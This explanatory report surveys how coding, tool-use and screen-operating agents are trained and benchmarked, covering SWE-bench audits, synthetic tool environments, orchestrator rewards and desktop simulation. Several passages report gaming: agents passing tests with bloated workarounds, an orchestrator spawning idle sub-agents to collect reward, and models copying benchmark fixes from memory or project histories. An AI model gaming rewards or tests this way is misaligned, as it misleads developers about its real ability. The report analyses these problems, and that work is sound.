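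This gives some support to the idea that skills learned from code carry over to mathematics, but there is a simpler explanation. The starting models had only been pre-trained, so almost any training in answering instructions might have raised their scores. The trajectories also contained the reasoning of GLM-4.7, a newer model. To show that the software tasks themselves were responsible, Fu and colleagues would have needed to train the same models on GLM-4.7's answers to another kind of task and compare the results.

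### What tests miss

A test checks only the result of running a program, so it cannot measure how well the code is written. In the Django task, an agent could leave the faulty pattern unchanged and paste a separate check for line breaks into both validators. It would earn the full reward, but programmers would then have to maintain two rules in each validator instead of one.

Tests also leave much of a program's behaviour unchecked. Kim and colleagues compared the requirements in their task descriptions with the grading tests and found that only 28% to 38% of the requirements in each round matched at least one test.

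Snorkel AI (2026), a company that supplies AI training data, measures part of the gap with its own benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench. The "basic" score counts solutions that pass the tests, and the "tasteful" score counts only those that also avoid bloated code and follow the project's conventions. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 56.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5 on 46.5%. On the tasteful score, Fable 5 led with 29.1%, and GPT-5.5 fell to 15.9%. The quality criteria rejected 72% of GPT-5.5's passing solutions and 37% of Fable 5's. Judgements of taste are less reliable than tests, but the difference between the two models is large.

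A developer can add such judgements to the training reward, but it then has to rely on another model as the grader, with the biases and blind spots that automated tests were supposed to avoid.

### How developers test coding agents

SWE-bench Verified was the standard benchmark for coding agents for about 18 months. The original SWE-bench took its problems from 12 Python repositories, and some were impossible to solve as written. OpenAI had three experienced programmers review each of 1,699 of these problems, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the result as a more reliable measure, and developers began to quote their scores on it whenever they released a model.

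In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score. It had examined 138 of the problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests were too narrow. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests were too broad, such as those that cover three bugs when the issue describes only one.

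Models had also learned some of the SWE-bench answers, because the problems come from public code that developers use for pre-training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Given only the ID of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the corrected pattern.

Later scores fit this account. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June from developers' own reports, Claude Mythos 5 scores 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, so it failed only 22 or 23 of the 500 problems. OpenAI had judged about 82 of the problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Mythos 5 must have solved at least about 60 of those, either by guessing what the hidden tests required or by remembering the original fixes.

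Nearly all the research on training data described above relies on this benchmark. Comparisons between two versions of the same base model are more reliable than absolute scores, because both versions had the same pre-training and so the same exposure to the answers.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose problems usually take longer to solve. When Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, introduced the benchmark, GPT-5 led with 23.3%, while most top models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later, the best score was 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking organisation Artificial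 Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied the answers from the projects' histories.

Developers still quote scores on the benchmark. The highest developer-reported score in a November 2026 list by Morph (2026), a company that sells tools for coding agents, is 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5. If 30% of the problems are broken, that model passed at least 66% of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so lenient that an incomplete solution can pass.

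Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has the top score, 61.5%, in Scale AI's own ranking, which runs every model in the same harness. The two lists include different models, so the harness explains only part of the gap, but it can change scores a great deal. Kim and colleagues raised a small model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 8.3% to 37.2% by giving it a simpler harness, while a much larger model scored 66.5% with both harnesses.

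Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers more than repairs to existing code, with 89 tasks in system administration, security, machine learning and other work that people do through typed commands. The developer-reported scores from June 2026 show how much a ranking depends on the choice of test.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | 88.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 84.3% |
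| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 83.4% |

GPT-5.5 trails Fable 5 by 21 points on SWE-bench Pro but by less than one point on Terminal-Bench, where GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's own Codex harness. Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests whether agents can complete business workflows, is much harder. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 had the top score in the summer of 2026, at 43.5%.

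## Training data for tool use

Programmers leave a public record of their bug fixes, but almost nobody publishes the function calls used to rebook a flight or correct an invoice. Companies keep such logs private, and most people do this work by clicking instead. Developers therefore have language models invent the tasks, and often the tools and the user as well. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) surveys the technical reports of five Chinese model families and concludes that synthetic data forms the core of their reinforcement learning for agents. None of the five developers released the data.

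### What the model sees and writes

The Chinese developer DeepSeek prints one invented task in full in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The budget for the second day depends on what that night's hotel costs. The model receives the request and descriptions of 15 functions. One of them, in the usual format and slightly simplified, looks like this:

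```
{
  "name": "get_infos_by_hotel",
  "description": "Get specified infos for given hotel.",
  "parameters": {
    "info_keywords": "list of text",
    "hotel": "text"
  }
}
```

The model has no access to the function's code, so it has to use the name, description and arguments to work out when a call would help and what to put in it. Planning the second day might begin as follows (the hotels and prices are made up).

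| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `get_all_hotels_by_city(city="Suzhou")` | Lakeside Hotel, Garden Inn |
| `get_infos_by_hotel(info_keywords=["price"], hotel="Lakeside Hotel")` | 860 yuan |
| `get_all_restaurants_by_city(city="Suzhou")` | a list of 30 restaurants |

The model could not have written the second call at the start, because the hotel's name appears only in the first result. The price then determines the user's other requirements. At 800 yuan or more, the user wants both restaurants rated at least 4.0, the two meals together under 350 yuan and an attraction ticket under 120 yuan. At 600 yuan, one restaurant rated 4.0 would be enough, and the ticket could cost up to 180 yuan. A model that fills in every argument correctly can still fail by applying the wrong set of limits.

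An agent connected to many outside services may have more functions available than it can usefully read about. *MCPDisCo* (2026) describes how, in that case, agents that use the Model Context Protocol can search for the relevant servers or tools before choosing a function and filling in its arguments.

### Kimi K2: simulated tools and users

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, wrote in *Kimi K2* (2025) that real services are expensive and complicated to set up in large numbers for training, and that many are private or closed to outsiders. It therefore did not rely on them alone, and its alternative produced tens of thousands of training examples.

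Moonshot first collected more than 3,000 real tool descriptions from Model Context Protocol projects on GitHub. It then had a model invent over 20,000 more, starting with broad categories such as financial trading and robot control, then moving to particular uses within each category, and then to functions for each use.

Moonshot then generated thousands of agents, each with different standing instructions and a different combination of tools. A model wrote tasks for each agent, ranging from simple to complex. Every task came with a rubric that listed what counts as success, which tools a good attempt should use, and what to check along the way.

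To produce a trajectory, Moonshot then ran three models together. One was the agent. Another played a user with an assigned personality and style of speech, and talked with the agent over several turns. The third simulated the tools. It tracked the state of the imaginary service, so that a booking made in one call still existed in the next, and it varied the outcomes to include partial failures and odd cases.

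Finally, a judge model compared each trajectory with the rubric. Moonshot kept the successful ones for supervised fine-tuning and discarded the rest, a procedure called rejection sampling.

The judge's accuracy matters most on hard tasks, which are also the ones an agent can learn the most from. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, then out of 100 attempts the judge keeps 27 good ones and 7 bad ones, so about a fifth of the training data is wrong. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, the judge keeps 4.5 good attempts and 9.5 bad ones on average, so about two-thirds of the data is wrong.

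### DeepSeek: tools that run and answers that code can check

DeepSeek used neither simulated tools nor a judge for its general tool-use tasks. An agent first collects real data, such as hotels and restaurants for the trip planner, and stores it in a database. It then writes the functions as working code, so a call returns only what is in the database.

The agent also writes a simple task, a program that solves it, and a program that checks the solution. DeepSeek lets the solving program call the functions and do calculations on the results, but not read the database directly, which guarantees that another agent could solve the task with the same tools. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises one of the two programs. Once the solution passes, the agent makes the task harder and updates both programs, adding functions if the existing ones are not enough.

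Trip planning suits this method because finding a plan that meets every condition requires searching a huge number of combinations, while checking a finished plan takes only a few lines of code. As with invented coding projects, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the solution and the check.

As a last filter, DeepSeek had its model try each task up to 100 times and kept only the tasks it solved at least once, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. Even a task that the model solves once in 100 attempts on average has a 63% chance of passing this filter, though one that it solves once in 1,000 has less than a 10% chance. The remaining tasks were also hard for other developers' models. On a random sample of 50, GPT-5 succeeded on the first attempt 62% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 34%, and DeepSeek's own earlier model, V3.2-Exp, 12%.

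These general tasks made up only about 5% of the 85,000 tasks DeepSeek used to train its agents. Most of the tasks, about 50,000, involved web search and used real tools. For these search tasks, agents picked obscure subjects, researched them and wrote questions. Several other agents then tried to answer, and DeepSeek kept a question only if its reference answer proved correct and every attempted answer was wrong.

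The small general set still seems to have mattered. DeepSeek took a copy of V3.2 that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning and trained it on these invented tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose tools were not in its training data. V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning for agents covered only code and search, showed no such improvement. The two models started from different points, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that training with a terminal and a search engine is not enough for a model to learn to use unfamiliar business software.

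Research groups have since produced far larger collections. *SynthTools* (2025) has 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments, all simulated by language models, and nearly 80,000 tasks. *TOUCAN* (2025) went the other way and drew 1.5 million examples from real Model Context Protocol servers. Size alone brings less and less, at least for small models. In *EnvFactory* (2026), going from 50 to 75 working environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, possibly because the later ones repeated the same kinds of tool. (The second step was also smaller, which explains some of the difference.)

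### Learning from users' failures

DeepSeek's newer report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a pipeline that starts with employees and outside partners using the latest model in their daily jobs. Some volunteered records and complaints. DeepSeek built mock tools that copied the input formats, outputs and restrictions of the interfaces in these records, which ranged from common office applications to specialised company systems. It could then recreate situations in which the model had failed and train the model on them repeatedly.

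DeepSeek also trains the model to build tasks. It rewards the model when a new task is difficult and has no serious flaw in its instruction, environment or grader. Whenever a task enters a new training run, DeepSeek uses the new attempts at it to check its quality again.

The company used standard training algorithms for this release and attributes essentially all the gains from this stage to better tasks and environments. If that is right, a large user base is a considerable advantage in tool use, because users run into failures that nobody would have thought to invent.

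### Orchestration

On a long job, an agent has to make correct tool calls and also plan, decide which calls can run at the same time, remember why it made the earlier ones and sometimes delegate part of the work.

Developers rarely grade the plan separately. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax treats each complete model output as one action, which may contain reasoning, a tool call, an instruction to trim the context, a message to another agent, or several of these. When the reward is for the final outcome, a plan scores well if the task succeeds. Kimi K2's rubrics are an exception. They list expected patterns of tool use, so the judge can reject a task that succeeded by luck.

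**Reasoning between calls.** DeepSeek's earlier reasoning model, R1, discarded its reasoning whenever a new message arrived. This is wasteful in tool use because every tool result arrives as a message, and the model has to reason through the whole problem again. V3.2 discards its reasoning only when the user sends a new message, and even then it keeps the tool calls and results. Some harnesses deliver tool results as user messages, which makes V3.2 discard its reasoning, so DeepSeek recommends turning reasoning off with those harnesses.

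DeepSeek had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, but none that combined them, so it instructed the model to call tools while it was still thinking. The model did this only some of the time, but those successes gave reinforcement learning a behavior to strengthen. Other developers buy such examples. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that demand for supervised fine-tuning was growing for this mixture of thinking and tool calls. Fine-tuning works with a single good trajectory, even where a reliable grader is hard to build.

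Reasoning helps much more on some tests than on others. With it, V3.2's score rose from 77.2% to 80.3% on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and from 26.5% to 38.0% on MCP-Mark, which uses Model Context Protocol tools. These figures compare reasoning with no reasoning, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from keeping the reasoning between tool calls.

In the trip example, the agent can request Suzhou's restaurants and attractions together, because neither list depends on the other. It can also write a short program that makes the calls and filters the results, so that only the useful part enters its context. *ProgAgent* (2026) tests how much such programs help as the amount of data grows. Each function returns a limited number of records per call, as real services do, so a bigger database requires more calls for the same task. When DeepSeek V4 Pro called the tools directly,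 the share of tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 95% in the smallest version of the environments to 42% in the largest. When it could call them from a program, the share stayed above 87%.

**Sub-agents.** Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the most detailed account of training a model to delegate. A main agent, or orchestrator, can create sub-agents and assign them parts of a job to do in parallel. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are fixed copies from earlier in training, and the orchestrator receives their reports as tool output. If all the agents were trained together, it would be unclear which one caused a job to fail, since one sub-agent may do its part correctly while another ruins the result.

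The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because without it the orchestrator tended to do everything itself. But with this reward it can create dozens of sub-agents that have nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards the share of assigned parts that the sub-agents finish. The last term scores the result. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the result.

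Moonshot also limits the time a job may take, which it measures in critical steps:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

The number of critical steps is the sum, over all stages, of the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest sub-agent. For a job of 40 one-step lookups, an orchestrator that spends one step dividing them equally among four sub-agents and one step combining the answers uses 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 critical steps. If it gives one sub-agent 31 lookups and the others three each, it uses 33. The count is therefore lower when the same work is divided evenly. Extra sub-agents that work alongside the slowest one do not add to the count, although the developer or the customer still has to pay for their tokens.

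The training tasks call for wide searches, long documents or many downloads that a single agent could hardly finish within its step limit. The instructions never mention working in parallel. Moonshot reports that the swarm finished wide searches up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines how many of the correct items an agent finds with how many of the items it returns are correct, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. Moonshot's product can now run up to 300 sub-agents at once, according to the overview of Kimi's agent features.

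### Where simulated tools mislead

Simulated tools remain popular because real ones are awkward to train on. *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses them because live servers limit the number of requests and become unstable under heavy use. Before returning a result, the model that simulates a tool checks that the call has every required argument, no invented ones and the correct data types.

These checks catch malformed calls but miss well-formed calls with the wrong details. Suppose a customer asks about order 10428 and the agent looks up order 10482. A real shop's system would return an error or another customer's order, but a language model simulating that system may well invent a plausible order in the customer's name. The agent then finishes the job, a judge that reads only the transcript finds nothing wrong, and the developer trains on a trajectory that contains the error. A tool backed by a database,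 like DeepSeek's, would have exposed the mistake.

Cleaning up the data can also bias it. SynthTools discards tools that its models cannot simulate reliably, which improves the remaining data but removes the services whose behaviour is hardest to predict. Requests can also be unrealistically complete. K2-Horizon requires some of its requests to include every name, date and ID the agent will need. Real customers leave details out, and an agent trained only on complete requests would get no practice in asking for them.

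Invented databases also tend to be small. *MUA-RL* (2025) starts its simulated services from the simplest possible database for each field. The drop from 95% to 42% in *ProgAgent* suggests that a small database can leave out much of a task's difficulty.

However, a trajectory can be useful even if some of it isn't true. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) extracts tool-use trajectories from ordinary text, with no predefined tools, and models trained on them improved considerably on benchmarks. The models probably learn, in part, the order in which people do things. Plausible results are good enough for learning that, but are less likely to be good enough for learning how a particular service fails.

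Most developers therefore mix sources. Moonshot uses real software for coding tasks, where it considers authenticity crucial. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) combines live servers, tools written in Python and simulated tools. Environments built from working code can also be unrealistic. *Agent-World* (2026) found that models trained in program-based synthetic environments improved broadly but were still clearly weak with particular services, including GitHub and the note-taking application Notion.

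### How developers test tool use

The best-known tests are τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench. The agent works in customer service, with functions for looking up and changing records, and must follow a written company policy even when the customer, played by a language model, wants something else. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses both tests as its examples of this kind of work. In τ²-bench the customer can also act on the shared environment (*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, 2026), so the agent sometimes has to guide the customer through a step that the agent cannot take itself.

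Other tests, including MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, connect the agent to Model Context Protocol servers for services such as GitHub and a web browser. In December 2025, DeepSeek compared six models on these tests and on Tool-Decathlon, a collection of long and varied tasks. All six models have since had successors, so the scores are more useful for understanding the tests than for judging what agents can do now.

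| Model | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe | MCP-Mark | Tool-Decathlon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 85.4% | 50.7% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 46.5% | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.3% | 45.9% | 38.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | 80.2% | 47.9% | 50.9% | 29.0% |
| MiniMax M2 | 76.9% | 29.4% | 24.4% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.3% | 35.6% | 20.4% | 17.6% |

Every model scored far higher on τ²-bench than on the other three benchmarks, and the best and worst models were only 11 points apart on it, compared with 30 on MCP-Mark. A developer could therefore have looked competitive on simulated customer service while being well behind on harder work with tools. The τ²-bench average also combines very different scores. V3.2 scored 96.2% on telecoms tasks, where there was little left to gain, and 63.8% on airline tasks.

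DeepSeek had V3.2 also play the customer in its τ²-bench run, and a more confused or more stubborn customer would probably have lowered the score. DeepSeek ran MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark in its own environment, which may differ slightly from the official one. V3.2 also lost points on MCP-Mark because it repeatedly checked its own work until it ran out of context. DeepSeek expects a harness with better context management to reduce this problem.

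## Training data for agents that operate a screen

Unlike an agent that calls tools, which works with text, an agent that operates a screen has to find the right button in a screenshot. Hardly anyone saves screenshots together with the clicks and the reasons for them, so developers have to produce most of this training data themselves.

### One step on the screen

In one task from the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), a user has a spreadsheet of orders open and asks an agent to show only the pending ones and save the file. The Shanghai company Qiji Zhifeng published the report in November along with three open-weight models for computer use. One step of the task might look like this (the screen details are made up).

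| Part of the step | Content |
|---|---|
| Screenshot | A table with the columns Order, Customer and Status, and a small arrow beside each heading |
| Reasoning | The Status column contains the word "Pending", so its filter menu should do the job. |
| Action | Left click at (600, 200) |
| New screenshot | An open menu under Status, with Pending, Shipped and Cancelled all ticked |

The NorthCUA models give positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, so that the same training works for any screen size. A pixel (x, y) on a screen W pixels wide and H pixels high becomes

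(1000x / W, 1000y / H)

If each axis of the screen is scaled to run from 0 to 1,000, an arrow at pixel (1152, 216) on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has the coordinates (600, 200). The harness converts the coordinates in the model's answer back into pixels.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the reasoning and the click from the request, the earlier steps and the current screenshot.

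Training data for agents that operate a screen is much scarcer than code, because there is no public archive of people doing routine office work on screen, such as processing invoices. To record new examples, a developer has to install each application, fill it with suitable files and sometimes obtain a licence or an account. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan AI Data Team, describes these requirements as a limit on how much specialised software the data can cover. Software updates also change interfaces, so old recordings go out of date.

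An agent also gets poorer feedback from a screen than from a command line, because a click returns only another picture, while a command returns a code that shows whether it worked. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks of 50 to 200 steps that receive a single score at the end, with no indication of which step went wrong. Even a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only about 37% of 100-step tasks without a mistake. Models therefore need examples of recovering from mistakes, and tidy demonstrations contain few of them.

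Developers use four main kinds of data to train these agents. The first pairs a screenshot and a description of a control with the control's position. The second is recordings of people doing tasks. The third is recordings of existing agents doing tasks, which are cheaper to produce than human demonstrations but need a judge to remove the failures. The fourth comes from the model being trained, which makes scored attempts at tasks in copies of applications and websites. Good copies are expensive, but an agent practicing on a real shop's website would place real orders and be exposed to hostile pages.

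### How NorthCUA's makers collected their data

The NorthCUA team made about 40,000 examples of locating a control on a screen. It gathered screenshots from public collections, websites and its agents' attempts, and used the program OmniParser to find the buttons and fields in them. A language model then wrote several requests for the same control, such as "Select the Week tab" and "Select week view".

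Icons need more work because similar ones can have different functions. In the drawing program Inkscape, for example, one alignment icon lines up separate objects and a very similar one lines up the text in a paragraph. In such cases, an agent looks up the icon in the program's manual and uses the surrounding panel to decide which function fits.

For whole tasks, the team started from whatever it already had:

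- **Software and files.** The system picks a function, such as filtering, and a file that suits it, and a language model writes a request.
- **Requests from forums and help sites.** These usually lack the files they refer to, so an agent finds or creates them. A request to compare orders with shipments needs two tables with matching order numbers.
- **Tasks that already have a checking script.** An agent changes the request, the starting files and the script together. It then runs the new script on results whose correct verdict is known. If the task is to approve some records and export a summary, the script must reject a result with no summary.

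Many tasks have no script to check the result, so the team uses another agent as the judge. The judge turns the request into separate questions. It can read the record of the attempt and inspect the machine the agent used. If the task was to export a report as a PDF, the record may show only that the agent clicked "Export". The judge checks that the file exists, opens it and compares it with the source. It gives evidence for each verdict and can leave a question unresolved. A judge that reads only a transcript, like the one Moonshot used for Kimi K2, cannot check the file this way.

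The judge also rates how the agent worked, including any detours or unrequested changes. The team can then leave out a successful attempt that would teach bad habits, or keep one in which the agent made a mistake and recovered well.

Ordinary attempts rarely solve the hardest tasks. One of the team's two ways to get usable trajectories from these tasks is to give the agent written notes on the lessons from earlier attempts. An agent building a sales dashboard in a spreadsheet drew its bars sideways, fixed them, and then failed because the charts had the wrong colours. The revised notes gave the correct settings for bar direction and colours, and a new attempt from the original file passed all 26 checks.

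The other way is to save the machine's entire state whenever the agent completes a stage. In a task to model a greenhouse café in the 3D program Blender, one attempt left the glass opaque. New attempts started from the saved scene, with the frame and furniture already in place, and two of them made the glass clear. This can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. If a task has three stages and the agent completes each one 20% of the time, it needs an average of 125 attempts to complete all three in a single run. With saved stages, it needs an average of five attempts per stage, or 15 in all, and each attempt covers only one stage.

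### What the training achieved

The team trained its models in three stages:

1. Broad training used more than 100,000 trajectories that the judge had accepted, with over 4 million steps, together with the locating examples.
2. Training on long tasks used about 3,000 trajectories with 310,000 steps, and the result of each one had to pass a script. These trajectories averaged about 100 steps, compared with about 40 in the first stage.
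3. Reinforcement learning used about 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks, with scripts as graders. The team chose tasks that the model had sometimes solved and sometimes failed in at least five trial attempts.

All three models started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Their scores on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday desktop tasks, rose as follows.

| | 9 billion parameters | 35 billion | 397 billion |
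|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 41.8% | 54.5% | 62.2% |
| After broad training | 68.7% | 68.3% | 75.8% |
| After long tasks | 76.1% | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 85.3% | 88.6% |

For the largest model, NorthCUA-Pro, imitating good trajectories accounts for about 24 of the 26 points gained. The comparison is slightly biased against reinforcement learning, which came last, when there was least left to gain. The Qwen3.5 scores may also come from a different set-up.

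The second stage mattered most for long tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder test, NorthCUA-Pro's rate of fully completed tasks rose from 9.3% to 27.3% after training on about a thirtieth as many trajectories as in the first stage. The team did not compare this with more training on the broad data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing long tasks checked by scripts.

One OSWorld 2.0 task gives an idea of what changed. A student has pictures of five exam questions and wants the papers they came from. Before the second stage, the 35-billion-parameter model matched the third question to a paper on a similar topic, delivered five neatly named files and earned 10% of the credit after 243 decisions. After it, the model found the exact question in a different paper, recovered another paper from the Trash folder and earned full credit in 124 decisions. (The two runs used somewhat different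 settings.)

The models also became very good at finding controls. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses dense professional software, NorthCUA-Pro located 93.3% of the targets, and the team measured 88.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. NorthCUA-Pro was weaker at noticing that a control was missing. On another test, it correctly declined to click for 75.9% of the absent targets. It had even more trouble moving between websites, completing 76.3% of tasks on a single site but only 35.4% of those that involved several.

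### Running a thousand desktops

Collecting millions of steps requires many computers running at once. Each attempt needs its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with an operating system and applications, because agents that shared one would change each other's files. *OSGym* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to run more than a thousand of these machines on a university budget.

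Much of the saving comes from sharing servers and disk storage. Desktops rarely need the processor at the same moment, so many can run on one large server as long as it has enough memory, which is cheaper than processors. Renting servers for 128 desktops cost about $300 a day with one desktop per server and about $30 with 64 per server. The desktops also share one copy of the 24-gigabyte system disk and store only their own changes, which cut the space for 128 of them from 3.1 terabytes to 366 gigabytes. On the cheapest hardware that Qin and colleagues priced, a desktop cost $0.23 a day.

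The researchers wrote 244 requests by hand and had existing open agents attempt them on 1,024 desktops. The agents produced 2,863 trajectories in 121 seconds, not counting set-up. A single desktop would have needed 32 hours. Renting the machines cost $43, or about 1.5 cents per trajectory. After supervised fine-tuning on this data and some reinforcement learning, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 56.3% on OSWorld-Verified.

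People are far slower. At ten seconds per step, a person would need about 11,000 hours to complete the 4 million steps in NorthCUA's broad training.

Even with cheap desktops, Qin and colleagues say, researchers still have to spend time writing tasks and the checks that go with them. A developer that skimps on this work may gain very little. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkyRL-Agent*, had so little training data that they took 32 tasks from OSWorld and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them with reinforcement learning. The training reward rose steadily as the model got better at those tasks, but its accuracy on the validation tasks barely moved, which meant it had not got better at using a computer.

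Cao and colleagues suspect that the tasks were too hard for such a small model, and note that earlier research found the same pattern. Their model also used a text description of the controls on the screen rather than screenshots. NorthCUA's models gained two to three points from reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks, after extensive supervised training. The two projects differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but 32 tasks is very little training for a model that must operate many applications.

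### Software the agent does not know

More attempts help little if the agent does not know how a program works. *OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collected data in scientific software by giving agents the documentation and tutorials that a new user would read.

Their system explores a program as a branching tree. It tries up to ten actions from the opening screen, up to seven from each of the next screens and up to four from each of those. After that, it follows a single path. It retrieves tutorials relevant to that part of the program, writes a task that fits them and continues until another model judges the task complete. If this takes more than 16 steps, the system discards the attempt. It saves the virtual machine at promising screens to return to them without repeating every click. In trial runs without documentation on two of the programs, about three-quarters of the paths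 hit the 16-step limit.

The result was 10,919 trajectories of about five steps each. Training on them raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score from 5.9% to 64.1% on ScienceBoard, a test of using scientific software on which people scored 59.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped generate the trajectories and judged them, scored 42.6%. A student model can outperform its teacher in this way because it learns from the teacher's successes, which the tutorials had made more common.

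Much of the gain came from typed commands rather than better clicking. In the molecular viewer ChimeraX, displaying hydrogen bonds takes ten actions through the menus and dialogs, or one command. Liu and colleagues' model scored 26.6% when trained on 20,000 steps from trajectories without such commands, and 55.0% when trained on the same amount of mixed data. On OSWorld, where the model could use only the mouse and keyboard, its score rose from 39.1% to 42.9%.

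*AutoGUIWorld* generates training data without running the actual software. A planning model writes a list of actions and how each should change the screen, and an image generator edits the current screenshot to match. After filtering, this produced 79,266 training steps. Training on them raised a 35-billion-parameter model's average score on OSWorld from 33.0% to 40.8%, so the model evidently learned something from the images about how programs respond. But an image of a saved document has no actual file behind it, so a script can't check whether the agent completed the task.

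### Recordings of people at work

Office workers' everyday computer use is a source of realistic training data. In April 2026, Meta introduced the Model Capability Initiative, which records what its employees type and where they click to train its models. Meta argued that agents for everyday tasks on computers need "real examples of how people actually use them" (quoted in Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). It said it would not use the data for anything else.

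More than 1,500 employees signed a petition in protest. According to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told an employee that there was no way to opt out on a work laptop. Bosworth had also described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and people direct and review them. Meta announced in the same month that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce, so employees had reason to fear that they were training their replacements.

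By June, Meta had partly relented, letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request.

Stan (2026), in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, reports that Meta paused the programme later that month because it had left sensitive data exposed. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026) described the programme as suspended after the protests and a leak that had exposed the recordings across the company. Accounts conflict on whether Meta ever trained a model on the data.

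The leak points to a problem that better consent would not solve, because a recording of someone's screen also captures messages from colleagues and customers who never agreed to be recorded. Keystrokes can also include passwords. A developer can avoid much of this by paying contractors to do set tasks on machines that contain no private information. The contractors know what they are recording, and each recording comes with a clear instruction. But the developer must pay for every hour, and staged tasks may lack the interruptions and half-remembered file names of real work.

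Recordings of ordinary work show what the worker clicked but not what they were trying to do, so a person or another model has to divide the recording into tasks and add the reasoning afterwards.

### OSWorld

Most of this research uses OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop software. Each task begins on a virtual machine with the files and applications already prepared. When the agent stops, a script checks the result. For the orders spreadsheet, such a script would open the saved file and check that the filter was on and no rows were missing. The agent's score is its average over all tasks.

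The human reference score on OSWorld, about 72%, comes from computer science students who had not seen the tasks before, so it reflects capable beginners rather than experts. The best model at the time scored about 12%. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 14.9% for its first model with computer use, using only screenshots, and in January 2025 OpenAI reported 38.1% for the model behind Operator. Researchers later fixed faulty tasks and graders and released the corrected benchmark as OSWorld-Verified, so newer scores are not strictly comparable with these. The leading models of 2026 score between about 83% and 89%.

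Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. *AutoGUIWorld* measured 33.0% for the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, while the *NorthCUA Technical Report* lists 54.5% for the same model. Only some developers give partial credit, and testers may leave out the eight tasks that need a Google Drive account. On the remaining 361 tasks, NorthCUA-Pro's one-point lead over Alibaba's Qwen-CUA-Max amounts to about four tasks, which could easily be chance.

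The test has also shaped the training data. Cao and colleagues trained on tasks from it, and Qin and colleagues wrote their requests in its style without copying any from it. A high score may therefore partly reflect familiarity with this type of task.

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 longer tasks in which later work depends on earlier results. The NorthCUA team's tables include both tests. The OSWorld 2.0 figures below count only tasks that the agent fully completed.

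| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| NorthCUA-Pro | 88.6% | 30.6% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 87.6% | 21.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 36.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% | 14.8% |
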